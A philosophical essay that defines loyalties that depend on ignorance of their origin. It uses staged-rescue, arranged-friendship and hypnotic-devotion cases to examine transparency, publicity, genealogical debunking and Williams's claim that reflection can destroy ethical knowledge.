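# Loyalties That Depend on Not Knowing Their Origin: Transparency and Publicity Conditions

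## What it means for a loyalty to depend on ignorance

Loyalty is a lasting attachment to a person, group or cause that leads its holder to stand by it when leaving would be easier. Parents, armies, employers and states try to foster loyalty through upbringing, ceremony, shared hardship or stories about a common past. An attachment is engineered if someone deliberately brought it about in its holder. Many engineered attachments last even after their holders learn how they arose. A man who finds out that his parents sent him to his cousins every summer so that he would grow fond of them will usually stay fond of them. But people would give up some loyalties if they learned how those loyalties came about, and it is not obvious whether this alone makes a loyalty defective.

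Philosophers have approached this issue in several ways. Plato imagined a "noble lie" that would bind citizens to their city. Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit considered moral theories implying that some people should not accept them (esoteric theories) or that nobody should (self-effacing theories). Bernard Williams asked which ethical convictions people could still hold once they understood them. John Rawls looked for principles of justice that all citizens could know. Writers on autonomy ask whether an attitude needs the right kind of history to count as a person's own.

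Three invented cases show how differently such attachments can arise.

In the staged rescue, a recruit loses her footing during a river crossing, and her commander goes in after her and pulls her out. From then on she is loyal to him. She takes the postings he asks her to and defends him when others in the unit complain. She does not know that he had loosened the safety rope himself because he wanted a soldier who believed she owed him her life.

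In the arranged friendship, two strangers sit next to each other at a concert, talk through the interval and become close friends over the following years. A colleague who knew them both had picked the seats because he thought they would get on. He told neither of them anything false, but he never mentioned that he had chosen the seats.

In the implanted devotion case, a man feels deeply devoted to the founder of the firm where he works. A hypnotist produced the feeling in a single session, at the founder's request, and then erased the man's memory of the session. It does not matter whether a real hypnotist could do this, because the case only needs a cause that gave the man no reason for what he feels.

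### The definition

John Kleinig, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, offers a working definition of loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an association one values for its own sake, at some potential cost to oneself. A disposition shows only when circumstances call for it, so tests of loyalty tend to be hypothetical. George Fletcher, whom Kleinig discusses, proposed that one person is loyal to another only if she would refuse to follow a competitor who beckoned. Kleinig replies that loyalty does not require a competitor. A friend who gets up at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down shows loyalty by bearing a cost. Both tests concern how the loyal person would act under a strain she may never meet. Dependence on ignorance likewise concerns how she would respond, but to a discovery rather than a temptation or a cost.

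A person's attachment is ignorance-dependent, with respect to some fact O about its origin, when three conditions hold:

1. She has the attachment.
2. She does not know O.
3. If she learned O and considered it calmly, while her other beliefs changed only as far as O required, she would no longer have the attachment.

"Origin" means the attachment's causal history, including who or what produced it, how, and for what purpose. The word "calmly" excludes the recruit who storms off for a week and then comes back. The restriction on other beliefs excludes cases where a messenger tells her about the rope and adds that the commander has been selling the unit's fuel. If she turns against him because of the fuel and not the rope, her loyalty did not depend on ignorance of its origin. Beliefs that follow from O do change, however. Once she knows about the rope, she can hardly go on thinking that the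 commander has been honest with her, and if that ends her loyalty, her case meets the condition.

A loyalty can have an unknown origin without depending on ignorance of it. Few people know the history of their own attachments. The two friends know no more about theirs than the recruit knows about hers, but they would probably laugh if they heard about the seats. A loyalty can also depend on ignorance without having been engineered. A woman may love a village because she believes that her grandparents came from it, when a clerk had copied the wrong name into a register. She may lose her attachment when she learns of the error.

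Whether an attachment meets the definition depends on its holder as well as its history. Kleinig describes two women whose husbands have been unfaithful. One sees her marriage as damaged but repairable, while the other sees hers as destroyed. Kleinig is discussing how the object of a loyalty can forfeit it, but discoveries about a loyalty's origins presumably work the same way. A second recruit with the same history might not care about the rope.

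People can also know what a practice is for without acting for that purpose. Queloz (2018), in *Williams’s Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, describes practices that serve a purpose only because people do not engage in them for the sake of that purpose. The example, from Williams's last book, is truthfulness. People need to pool information because they are in different places at different times, but much of the benefit of one person's accuracy and sincerity goes to others. If everyone were truthful only when it benefited them, free riders would ruin the pool. It works when people value truthfulness for its own sake, which they can do while knowing why the practice requires it. Queloz argues that someone who follows this explanation to its end finds nothing to suggest that she has been deceiving herself, and that her regard for the truth is "stable under reflection".

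Condition 3 requires that the holder *would* lose the attachment, but not that she *ought* to. One of the friends might drop the other after learning about the seats because it hurt her pride to have been managed, even though nothing she valued in him had changed. The devoted man might learn all about the hypnosis, agree that it gave him no reason for his devotion, and still feel as devoted as before.

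Work by Ashley Purdy and Simon Keller gives some reason to expect the second kind of mismatch to be common. Purdy argues that loyalty is insensitive to judgement. On this view, a loyal person acts as soon as she sees that an act would help, and she may be unwilling to reconsider even when she sees that good judgement recommends against it. Keller accuses people of bad faith about the loyalties they did not choose, especially patriotism, because they discount whatever challenges those loyalties. If Purdy and Keller are right, many loyalties would survive discoveries that ought to end them, so surviving disclosure is weak evidence that a loyalty is sound. Kleinig, however, suspects that Purdy has described a perversion of loyalty. The trust that goes with loyalty ordinarily rests on a judgement that its object deserves trust, and doubt about that judgement can overcome the reluctance to reconsider.

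Using "would" rather than "ought" in the definition also leaves open whether ignorance-dependent loyalties are defective. If "ignorance-dependent" meant that the holder ought to give up the attachment on learning the truth, all such loyalties would be defective by definition.

### Cause and ground

The cause of an attachment explains why somebody has it. Its ground is what she would cite as her reason for it. The recruit would say that she is loyal because the commander saved her from an accident at some risk to himself. The loosened rope is part of the cause of her loyalty. Since there was no accident, her ground is a false belief about how that loyalty arose. Each of the friends would cite the other's jokes, help during an illness, and years of conversation, but not the seats. The devoted man may have nothing to cite, or he may cite the founder's vision, which did not help cause his devotion.

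Kleinig distinguishes explaining loyalties from justifying them. Explaining how people acquire their loyalties does not justify those loyalties, which need justification because they favor their objects. An unflattering explanation does not discredit them either. Even if loyalty began as a mechanism for defending the group against threats, he writes, this would not discredit what it has since become for reflective beings. People can also come to value an association for its own sake, whatever first drew them to it.

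The recruit's loyalty may have changed in this way. It probably began as gratitude, which Kleinig distinguishes from loyalty. The man whom the Good Samaritan rescued, he notes, owed him gratitude but no loyalty, since gratitude repays a benefit while loyalty sustains an association. Suppose that after five years she would cite the commander's fairness and his care for the unit as her reasons for loyalty. Neither reason involves the river, so it is no longer clear that learning about the rope would end her loyalty, though it would give her cause to question how well she had judged his fairness.

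### Disclosure, transparency and publicity

Disclosure means that the holder of a loyalty learns its origin. It is actual when, for example, a retired sergeant writes to the recruit and tells her about the rope, and hypothetical when someone only asks what would happen if she knew. A loyalty can fail the hypothetical test even if no letter ever arrives, and that failure does not settle whether the sergeant ought to write. Her reaction to an actual letter is an imperfect guide to what she would conclude after calm consideration, since it can be affected by the letter's tone, the motive behind it, or the kind of day she is having.

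A transparency condition requires that an attachment or practice be able to survive its holders' understanding of how it works and how it arose. A publicity condition requires principles that everyone can know and accept, while knowing that others know and accept them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes general knowledge, where each person knows something or is able to know it, from mutual knowledge, where each also knows that the others know.

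Suppose every soldier in the unit has heard about the rope and stayed loyal, but each believes she alone has heard. No soldier's loyalty depends on her own ignorance of the rope. But each stays partly because she believes the others trust the commander without reserve, so the unit might still break up if somebody mentioned the rope at dinner. A publicity condition would detect this weakness, which a transparency condition would miss.

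Publicity conditions apply mainly to rules and institutions. The same encyclopedia entry takes an example from the legal philosopher David Luban, in which the courts aim at peace, but citizens accept their rulings because they believe the courts aim at justice. Each citizen's attachment to the courts may then depend on not knowing what the courts aim at.

### What "defective" may mean, and why "thereby" matters

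Someone who calls the recruit's loyalty defective could mean several things. The simplest is that it lacks good grounds. The recruit's loyalty rests on a false belief and the devoted man's rests on nothing, but the two friends have good grounds for theirs.

A different complaint is that the attachment is not the holder's own. This fits the implanted devotion best, since the man's judgement had no part in producing it. It fits the recruit less well, because she responded to what she took to be a brave act much as a sensible person would, and the commander exploited her judgement without bypassing it.

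The complaint may instead be that someone did wrong by creating the attachment or keeping it going. The commander endangered the recruit and has deceived her by staying silent ever since, and the founder and the hypnotist interfered with a man's mind. But these are faults in what other people did, and it takes a further argument to show that the loyalty itself is faulty. If a child loves a country whose schools lied to her, for example, the schools did wrong, but that doesn't by itself show anything wrong with her love.

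Finally, a loyalty that depends on ignorance is fragile. A single letter could end the recruit's loyalty, and anyone who relies on her has reason to worry about that. But this fragility is probably not always a fault. Kleinig holds that loyalty is a virtue only when the loyal person is open to corrective criticism, and a loyalty that no discovery could weaken would be blind. If the rope is a good reason for leaving, it is to the recruit's credit that she would leave.

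None of these complaints is about who or what the person is loyal to. The commander may be an excellent officer and the founder a kind man. Loyalty to a murderous regime is open to a much more serious objection, which applies however the loyalty arose.

Does depending on ignorance make a loyalty defective? The recruit's loyalty may well be defective, and it would end on disclosure, but the fact that it would end might be what makes it defective or only a symptom of some other fault, such as a false ground. Critics of ideology face the same choice. According to *Theories of Ideology*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways of attacking an ideology: for the faulty processes by which people form and accept its beliefs, for its bad effects, and for its genesis. A genetic critic claims that anyone who understands how the ideology arose and spread will have conclusive reason to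 reject it, which seems to make the origin itself the fault. Yet in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in discussing Jürgen Habermas, Geuss observed that critics who trace an outlook to the position of a particular class are really objecting to the falsity that such an origin makes likely, which would make the origin evidence of a fault rather than the fault itself.

In his political philosophy, Immanuel Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, the principle behind them, is incompatible with publicity. He compared this test to an axiom and gave no proof of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity doubts that it holds as stated. A police raid on the local mafia would fail if its date were announced, but that does not make the raid unjust. The result also depends on how specifically the maxim is phrased, since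 the police could announce a general policy of surprising criminals without defeating it. A person's reaction to the origin of a loyalty likewise depends on how that origin is described. One of the friends may recoil if she is told that a third party manipulated her social life, but may not if she is told about a colleague and two concert seats.

Luban answers this difficulty by arguing that a doctrine that would defeat itself if made public is shown to be suspect only if the mechanism behind the defeat rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. If people would turn against a doctrine merely because they like simple or undemanding doctrines, their opposition is little evidence of whether it is just.

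Loyalties can be treated similarly. If the recruit would leave because the commander deceived and endangered her, she has a good reason to leave, and the dependence of her loyalty on ignorance is a sign of a real wrong. It is no such sign in the case of the friend who would leave out of pride. On this view, the dependence is never itself the fault. Anyone who thinks it is needs a case with no other fault: the grounds for the loyalty are true, nobody deceived or manipulated the holder, the attachment is hers by any other measure, and she would still give it up on learning where it came from. The proud friend comes close to such a case, and the two views disagree about whether anything is wrong with her friendship before she finds out.

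## Five ways in which learning the origin can end an attachment

The proud friend would end a friendship over two concert seats, though she has learned nothing bad about the person she was fond of. The recruit would end her loyalty over a loosened rope after learning that her commander could have drowned her. We therefore need to know how a discovery ended an attachment before we can draw conclusions from the loss.

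Learning the origin of an attachment can end it in at least five ways. The discovery may show that the holder's reason for the attachment was false, or give her reason to distrust the judgement behind it. It may restore knowledge that is incompatible with the attachment. It may expose a wrong that she resents. It may also spoil the feeling without giving her any reason against it. Several of these can happen at once, as they do in the recruit's case.

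### A false ground

The recruit's ground was a belief about the origin of her loyalty, so news about that origin can refute it directly.

The cause of an ordinary belief can also be its ground. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because one remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also a reason for it. Someone who found out that he had misheard the name would lose that reason. The recruit's memory of the river similarly sustains her loyalty and is what she would cite to defend it.

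She is right that the current was strong, and she may be right that the commander risked his life when he went in after her. But gratitude for a rescue depends on believing that the rescuer did not arrange the danger, so a woman carried out of a burning house owes her rescuer no thanks if he set the fire.

A false ground need not involve wrongdoing. Suppose the recruit was half-conscious when another soldier pulled her out, and the commander happened to be kneeling beside her when she woke. He never realised that she credited him with the rescue. If she learns the truth years later, she has nothing to hold against him, but she has lost her reason for being loyal to him rather than to the other soldier.

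In both versions, the loss of her loyalty shows that it responded to reasons and that her reason was a bad one. Her gratitude rested on a mistake before she found out, and it would have done so for the rest of her life if nobody had told her.

### A judgement she can no longer trust

Learning where a loyalty came from can also make a person doubt her ability to judge its object, even if it refutes nothing she believes about that object. People often raise this challenge by saying "you just believe that because", as when someone tells a socialist that he only believes in equality because his parents did. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised it against himself in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. He grew up in the North American communist movement and kept the egalitarian views he learned there, but he knew that he might have acquired milder views, with equally good support, in a richer part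 of Montreal.

Cohen imagines identical twins who grew up apart and meet after twenty years. One is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both of them to keep their convictions, although neither has heard a new argument. They could retreat to the Christianity they share, but only until they meet a third sister who is Jewish. They could then retreat to belief in God, but only until they meet a fourth who is an atheist. He thinks people without a twin face the same difficulty, because a plausible story about a hypothetical twin should trouble them just as much.

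He sets out the reasoning in three premises, which in slightly simplified form are these:

1. If you know that you have no good reason to believe one thing rather than a rival thing, believing it is irrational.
2. You have no such reason unless you can justifiably think your grounds better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people can come to see that their upbringing, and not any superiority in their grounds, explains why they hold their own belief instead of the rival one.

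The argument seems to imply that a great many people hold irrational beliefs about religion and politics, though nobody normally accuses them of irrationality in these matters. Cohen was not sure that the argument is sound, but rejecting it means rejecting one of three plausible premises.

His point is compatible with people having grounds for their childhood beliefs and examining them. The twins may both have thought hard about their faith. He also didn't think that a contingent cause is enough to discredit a belief. Someone who would have believed the earth was flat if his parents had taught him so can still point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. The contingent cause is a problem for the twins because neither can point to comparable evidence.

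Cohen accepts that each community develops a deeper case for its own view than outsiders ever hear, but this doesn't help the Presbyterian, who has no reason to think that her sister's case for Catholicism is any shallower than her own for Presbyterianism. Someone might still dismiss religion and politics as subjects in which people believe things too fervently, so Cohen gives an example from academic philosophy. In 1961 he chose to do graduate work at Oxford rather than Harvard. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it.

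Martijn Boot, in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, calls Cohen's argument fallacious. An obvious objection is that the cause of a belief differs from the reasons for it. A woman who took up chemistry only because a cancelled bus left her outside a lecture hall may know a great deal of chemistry, since the accident led her to good evidence. Cohen could agree, because his complaint is about cases where both sides have equally good grounds, not about accidents as such. But then it is unclear how much a belief's origin adds to his argument. The Presbyterian would face nearly the same problem if she met a Catholic with equally good grounds and knew nothing about how either of them grew up. Knowing about her upbringing matters mainly because it stops her from attributing the disagreement to her own better reasoning.

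Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the worry that learning the contingent origins of our beliefs and concepts will cast doubt on them. One defence of critics who appeal to origins is that these critics undermine the justification of a belief or the aptness of a concept. Srinivasan argues that this defence is less promising than it first seems, and suggests asking instead what our ways of representing the world do. The recruit might ask what her loyalty does. Perhaps it fills postings nobody else wants and makes it harder for others to complain. These effects could give her a reason to leave even if all her beliefs about the commander were justified, but she could have noticed them without hearing about the rope.

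An explanation must also account for the loyalty it is supposed to discredit. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, makes this point about loyalty to relatives. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer had argued that evolution would favour a belief in special duties to family whether or not such duties exist, so the belief's popularity is poor evidence for it. Hooker gives the example of Jack, who is too old to have more children and can help either his elderly mother or his 33-year-old daughter. If the help would benefit his mother much more, most people think he should help her. Evolution would presumably favour helping the daughter, who may still pass on his genes, so it does not readily explain or discredit the common view. The recruit's case allows a similar reply. The rope may explain why she began to trust her commander, but perhaps not why, years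 later, she trusts him with money but never with a map.

Loyalties to causes are more open to Cohen's challenge than loyalties to people. Egalitarians and their opponents make claims that cannot both be true. But suppose twins are adopted by different mothers, and each is devoted to her own. Each twin can think that her sister's devotion is as well placed as hers, because neither has to believe that her mother is the better one. Their devotion also has grounds that an outsider lacks. *Vindicating Reasons*, a paper on genealogy, warns against assuming that every reason for valuing something must be available to people who do not already value it. The warning applies naturally to families, whose members learn what is good about their life together by living it.

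When someone has engineered an attachment, the most useful question is whether the same method would have worked just as well for an object that didn't deserve it. The commander who staged a rescue to impress a recruit could have done so however badly he treated his soldiers, so the recruit's first impression is almost no evidence of his merit. The colleague who seated two people together at a concert did so because he knew them both and thought they would get on. Learning this should, if anything, make the friends more confident that they suit each other.

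Distrust of this kind can end a loyalty even if its object was worthy. The recruit has learned that one source of her good opinion of the commander is unreliable. That gives her a reason to reassess the commander without relying on that source, and she might then decide to stay.

### Knowledge that the attitude cannot coexist with

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines learning that he is fatally ill. He wants to believe that he is healthy, so he pays a hypnotist to give him that belief. The hypnotist must also make him forget the session, because if he remembered it he would know that the belief was false. Parfit thinks that people who use hypnosis to change their beliefs about what is rational, merely because the change would benefit them, also could not keep the new beliefs if they remembered why they had them.

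Bernard Williams explained in "Deciding to Believe" why such projects need forgetting. To believe something is to take it to be true. If a man could acquire a belief by willing it, he could acquire it whether or not it was true, and if he knew he had done so, he could not regard it as a belief about how things are. Williams considers a father whose son has almost certainly drowned at sea. If the father wants his son to be alive, a hypnotist cannot help him. If he wants only the comfort of believing it, a hypnotist might help, but evidence of the death would keep turning up and he would have to keep avoiding it. Williams thought that a person who did this could end up losing all sense of what is real. The founder in the implanted devotion case has a smaller version of this problem. He has erased his memory of the session, but the hypnotist's invoice may still be in the firm's accounts.

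Jon Elster described a wider class of such states in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called them "essentially by-products", meaning that they come about only as side effects of actions taken for other ends. Trying to be spontaneous tends to prevent spontaneity, and behaviour designed to impress people stops impressing them once they notice the design. One person can sometimes produce such a state in another, as long as the other does not realise what the first is doing. Loyalty within a unit may be like this. Soldiers grow close by getting supplies over a mountain in bad weather, but they might not if they knew that the crates were empty and the march was meant only to make them fond of one another.

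However, a state that someone can acquire only in ignorance may still survive once they learn its origin. An insomniac who falls asleep because her husband deliberately read her a dull book does not lose that night's sleep when she hears about it at breakfast. The soldiers may laugh about the empty crates ten years later and be as close as ever. An attachment depends on ignorance in this way only if the holder needs the ignorance to keep it, not just to form it.

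Beliefs often meet that condition. Feelings are less likely to, and Cohen remarks that it is easier to accept the past's hold on our feelings than its hold on our beliefs. The devoted man's attitude probably includes both beliefs and feelings. If he thinks the founder is a visionary only because of the hypnosis, he should stop thinking so when he learns about it. The warmth he feels when the founder walks into the room may continue, much as a fear of dogs can persist in someone who knows that this dog is harmless.

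Remembering the session would also remind Parfit of his diagnosis, so he would learn that he was ill after all, whereas the devoted man would learn nothing about the founder, who might really be a visionary. Hypnosis left the devoted man with no reason for his devotion. This is a less serious fault than having a false reason, and he could in principle correct it by finding out what the founder has done.

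### A wrong done by the object of the loyalty

The commander's treatment of the recruit gives her another reason to leave, one she would have even if she had never based her loyalty on the rescue. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson described resentment as a reaction to the ill will or indifference others show us. The commander showed at least indifference, and it would be strange if the recruit felt nothing about it.

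Resentment can replace an attachment even when the grounds for the attachment are true. Suppose that one of the two friends had noticed the other weeks before the concert, asked the colleague for the seat next to hers, and pretended to be a stranger. The jokes and the help during her illness were genuine. Her only false belief about what he is like as a companion was that he was honest with her, but she may still be unable to forgive him once she learns what he did.

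Her loss of affection mainly shows something about him. He did something that gave her a claim against him, and she can now press it. Her earlier affection was not unreasonable, given what she had seen of him. Resentment also differs from the loss of a false ground in that the other person can do something about it. He can apologise, explain himself and behave better, and she may forgive him. The commander cannot make the staged rescue real by apologising, though he might give the recruit other reasons to stay.

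### A disturbance that gives no reason

Sometimes learning the origin of an attachment spoils it without giving the person a reason to abandon it. A woman who has loved a song since she was fifteen reads that a committee chose its chorus after testing twelve versions on paid listeners. Her opinion of the song's merits doesn't change, but she can no longer hear it without picturing the committee. The proud friend may also find that she can no longer sit across a table from the man she met at the concert without thinking about the seating plan.

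If the friend believed that chance had brought them together, and treasured the friendship partly for that reason, then she has lost one of her grounds for it, because the belief was false. This is so even though an outsider may think the ground silly. Her reaction is mere disturbance only if she would never have cited the chance meeting as a reason and does not think, on reflection, that the arrangement makes the friendship any less good.

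Most disturbances pass, and if her fondness returns by the spring, the friendship was never ignorance-dependent. But she may consider everything calmly, agree that nothing is wrong with the friendship, and wish she could have it back, yet still be unable to recover her fondness. Her loss then meets the definition, but it shows very little about the worth of the friendship, only something about how her feelings work.

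### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms can occur together, so the holder may not know which one ended her loyalty. Changing one detail of the story at a time helps to distinguish them.

Suppose the sergeant had loosened the rope, and the commander knew nothing about it when he jumped in. Her loyalty to the commander would then have a good ground, and the sergeant would deserve her anger. Suppose instead that the commander had loosened it, but only to train the unit in river rescues, and had posted swimmers downstream. Her resentment should weaken, but there would still have been no accident.

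It also helps to imagine telling someone who knows the people involved but has no feelings at stake. If that person would see a reason for the holder to leave, the discovery probably gives her one. If he would only be puzzled that she minds, the discovery is more likely to have just disturbed her, though he may not know what she valued. Finally, the holder can wait, since anger and embarrassment usually fade with time, while a missing reason for the attachment stays missing until she finds another.

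| Test | Staged rescue | Arranged friendship, with the proud friend | Implanted devotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the engineer | The sergeant did it: she has reason to stay with the commander | A ticket machine did it: her pride is unhurt | A fever did it: the devotion still has no ground |
| Make the motive benign | She resents him less, but there was still no accident | The motive was already kind, and she minds anyway | The founder meant to cure the man's despair: still no ground |
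| Tell a third party | He sees a reason to leave | He sees no reason to end the friendship | He sees nothing that supports the devotion |
| Wait | The anger may fade, but the old ground does not return | The fondness probably returns | The feeling may return, but without a ground |
| Likely mechanism | False ground and resentment | Disturbance | Knowledge incompatible with the belief in the founder |

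These results are not conclusive. The fever case, for instance, removes both the hypnotist and the founder's wrong. It shows that the devotion would lack a ground even if nobody had done wrong, but it does not show that the man has nothing to resent in the original case. Distrust of judgement is absent from the last row because it accompanies other mechanisms here. The recruit has reason to doubt her early opinion of the commander, and the devoted man has reason to doubt any opinion of the founder he formed under the influence of the hypnosis.

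### Grounds that come later

All these tests treat the attachment as if it still rested on whatever started it. After some years, it may rest instead on the relationship itself. Niko Kolodny's "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) argues that the reason for loving someone is the relationship one has with her, including the history one shares, and that to love her is partly to value that relationship for its own sake. Kolodny rejects the common view that we love others for their qualities, such as wit or kindness, because we would then have as much reason to love anyone else with the same qualities, and less reason to love an old friend whose wit had faded.

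This explains why the friends can shrug off the news about the seats. The colleague arranged only one evening, and in the years that followed each of them repeatedly chose to call the other. Their friendship now rests on that shared history, of which the seating plan is a small and fairly amusing part.

It is harder to say whether years count when one person spent them deceiving the other. If the commander sat with the recruit in hospital for two nights, that happened even though he was lying to her. But a friendship, as Kolodny understands it, consists partly in each person's concern for the other. If the commander visited only because she was useful to him, the relationship she valued never existed, however long it seemed to. If he came to care about her, it did exist, though it began badly and he was hiding that from her.

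Even then, not every year counts equally. She accepted a posting in the far north because she thought she owed him her life. His lie led to that sacrifice, so it would be odd for him to cite the sacrifice as part of what they have built together. One can ask of each episode in their history whether it would have meant the same to her had she known about the rope. The posting would fail this test, though the nights in hospital might pass it. Whatever passes can still be a reason for her attachment, but she may reasonably decide that what he did outweighs it.

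Her view of his fairness needs similar scrutiny, because her gratitude to him may have led her to excuse things that others noticed. Soldiers who never owed him anything can judge his fairness more reliably. If they also think him fair, her later reason for loyalty does not depend on what happened at the river.

An obvious worry about allowing later grounds is that an engineer could produce an attachment and wait for it to become justified. People spend time with those they are attached to, so the attachment would create the shared history that then justifies it. After ten years of serving the firm, the devoted man too may say that outsiders cannot see what those years mean to him.

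Ordinary friendships also start from something slight, such as a shared joke or neighbouring desks, and become worth valuing through what the friends do afterwards. Time alone is not enough. The devoted man has been loyal to the founder for ten years, but they have shaken hands perhaps four times, so he has hardly any relationship with the founder to value. He may have a real relationship with his colleagues. If he learned about the hypnosis, he might sensibly lose his devotion to the founder but stay at the firm because of his colleagues.

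### Whether the loss shows a defect

If people lose attachments for such different reasons when they learn the origin, the fact that someone would leave if she knew is not enough to criticize her loyalty. If the news would merely disturb her, it is hard to see how her reaction could make the attachment defective before she hears it. In the other cases, her leaving would indicate a problem that existed before she found out, and that would exist even if she were too stubborn to change her mind.

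This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks a loyalty can be defective simply because it depends on ignorance. They could argue that an attachment is faulty if it can collapse without the person having a reason to give it up, at least when other people have to rely on it. More ambitiously, they could look for a reason to leave that the five mechanisms omit. For example, the devoted man might look into the founder's record, admire it, forgive the hypnosis, and still object that somebody else chose what he would care about.

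## Williams on how reflection can destroy ethical knowledge

Someone who gives up a loyalty after learning its origin may conclude that it never taught her anything. She used to call one person a traitor and another a good comrade, and she now thinks she was only repeating what others had trained her to say. It seems natural to infer that her judgements were always worthless if she can't keep making them once she understands where their terms came from.

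Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, gave a reason to doubt this inference. He argued that people can have ethical knowledge, lose it by reflecting on their way of life, and still recognise afterwards that it was knowledge. He called his conclusion, that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge", un-Socratic. Socrates thought that nothing unreflective could be knowledge, so reflection had no knowledge to destroy. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams's philosophy, finds no sign that he ever changed his mind about this conclusion.

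### Thick concepts

Williams's argument is about what he called thick ethical concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives kind, tactful, selfish and cruel as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as right, bad and ought. A thick concept is "world-guided", because the facts settle whether it applies, and "action-guiding", because when it applies, someone usually has a reason to do something.

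Chastity is a good example. If a villager calls his neighbour unchaste because she was out all night, but she was nursing her sister, he is wrong and the other villagers can correct him. If he is right, they have what they regard as a reason to disapprove of her. If he had said only that she did something bad, they would have learned almost nothing about what she did.

Prescriptivists, most famously R. M. Hare, thought that such concepts can be separated into a description, which picks out certain acts, and a prescription, which condemns or commends them. On this view, an outsider could keep the description, drop the prescription, and have a neutral word for exactly the same acts.

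Williams saw no reason to think that a neutral word of this kind must exist. Suppose an outsider decides that "unchaste" means "has sex outside marriage". He is puzzled when the villagers apply it to a letter and to a way of dancing, but not to a bride who was pregnant at her wedding. The villagers agree without consulting a list, because they share a concern that connects the cases. The outsider can learn to predict what they will say only by imagining having that concern, though he doesn't have to adopt it.

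If Hare were right, reflection would destroy very little knowledge, because villagers who stopped disapproving of unchastity could restate in neutral words everything they used to know.

### The argument in outline

The argument runs through two chapters of the book. Applied to chastity, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The concept of chastity is thick, so people who have it can apply it correctly or incorrectly.
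2. Imagine a society in which everyone uses such concepts and nobody asks whether they ought to.
3. The members' judgements about who is chaste can be true, and the members would judge differently if the facts were different. So these judgements can be knowledge.
4. If the members begin to ask whether theirs is a good way to live, they may lose the outlook that gave the concept its point. They can then no longer make such judgements in their own voice.
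5. The thin concepts they are left with, such as right and wrong, do not give them knowledge of the same kind.
6. They cannot knowingly return to the old outlook while they remain aware of what led them out of it.
7. So reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, and the knowledge stays lost for as long as the reflection continues.

### Why the villagers can have knowledge

Williams called the imagined society "hypertraditional". Its members are as alike as possible and reflect on their practices as little as possible. He knew that many real traditional societies question themselves, but he left this out to examine unreflective judgement on its own.

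Williams used a standard account of knowledge, on which a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and the link between the belief and the truth is not accidental. If I see that a die has come up six, I know that it has, because if it had come up four I would have seen that instead. Robert Nozick said that such a belief "tracks the truth". The villagers' beliefs about chastity can also track the truth, since they would have withdrawn the charge if they had known about the sick sister.

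The remaining question is whether such judgements can be true. One objection is that an outsider who calls a statement true must be willing to make it himself, and an outsider who does not use the concept will not call anyone unchaste. Williams replied with the example of a school whose pupils call one of its buildings "Weeds", a name that only members of the school may use. An outsider therefore cannot himself say that Robertson is at Weeds, but if Smith, a pupil, says so, the outsider can report that what Smith said is true.

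Some local judgements are false, however. Williams thought that claims about magic are at least partly claims about causes. A man who says that his neighbour's curse killed the cow may have followed every local rule for identifying curses, but he does not know that the curse killed it, because curses do not kill cows.

The hardest question is whether ethical judgements resemble magical ones in this respect. Calling someone unchaste may imply that it is right to treat her as the villagers treat unchaste women. An outsider who thinks this treatment wrong would then have to call the judgement false. Williams answered that it depends on how we understand the villagers' practice. If we take them to be seeking the truth about values, like other peoples, their judgements will have general implications that they have never examined and that probably won't hold up. If we take their judgements as part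 of a way of living they have come to inhabit, we need not read such implications into them. Williams favoured the second reading, which is the only one on which the villagers have knowledge.

This makes his conclusion conditional, and a reader may reasonably doubt that the condition holds. A villager who heard an outsider say the neighbour had done nothing to deserve disapproval would probably think the outsider was contradicting him. If so, the general claim was part of what he meant, even though he had never thought about it.

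### What reflection takes away

Learning where a way of seeing things came from does not always disturb it. People who study colour vision, for example, still see colours. As Williams pointed out, the explanation of colour vision also justifies it, because it shows how seeing colours helps us find our way around the physical world.

An explanation of the concept of chastity might similarly show that it helps the villagers find their way around their social world. But every set of concepts that people live by does this for some social world. Once the villagers know of other ways to live, they will want to know whether their own is good compared with the rest, and they can't learn this from the history of their concept. This is one reason learning an origin tends to unsettle ethical attachments more than it unsettles perception.

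Suppose Marta grew up in the village, kept a diary, and moved away at twenty. The villagers had cared about chastity partly because they believed that a single lapse ruins a person's character for good. Marta comes to see that this is false, and that the concept had done much to keep women indoors. At fifty she reads in her diary that one cousin was chaste and another was not. She sees that she was right about both by the standards everyone shared, and she could still predict what her younger self would have said about a third. But she would no longer call anyone chaste or unchaste.

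According to Williams, she has lost the ability to form beliefs like her old ones. This does not mean that those beliefs have stopped being true or that she never had the knowledge she thought she had. She now sees them as an outsider would, as knowledge she does not share. Thinking about what is right in general will not replace that knowledge. Williams held that there could be at most one piece of ethical knowledge at that general level, that a certain kind of life is best for human beings, and he doubted that anyone would establish even that.

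Marta also cannot decide to go back. Williams allowed that a person might set out to become less reflective, but she could not keep that aim in mind while pursuing it, and if she succeeded she would have forgotten it. Parfit's patient had to forget his hypnosis for a similar reason. The problem is worse for a whole society, because some people will not want to take part and will keep reminding the others. Attempts to restore old ways of life therefore often have results that Williams called "ludicrous on a small scale and hideous on a larger one".

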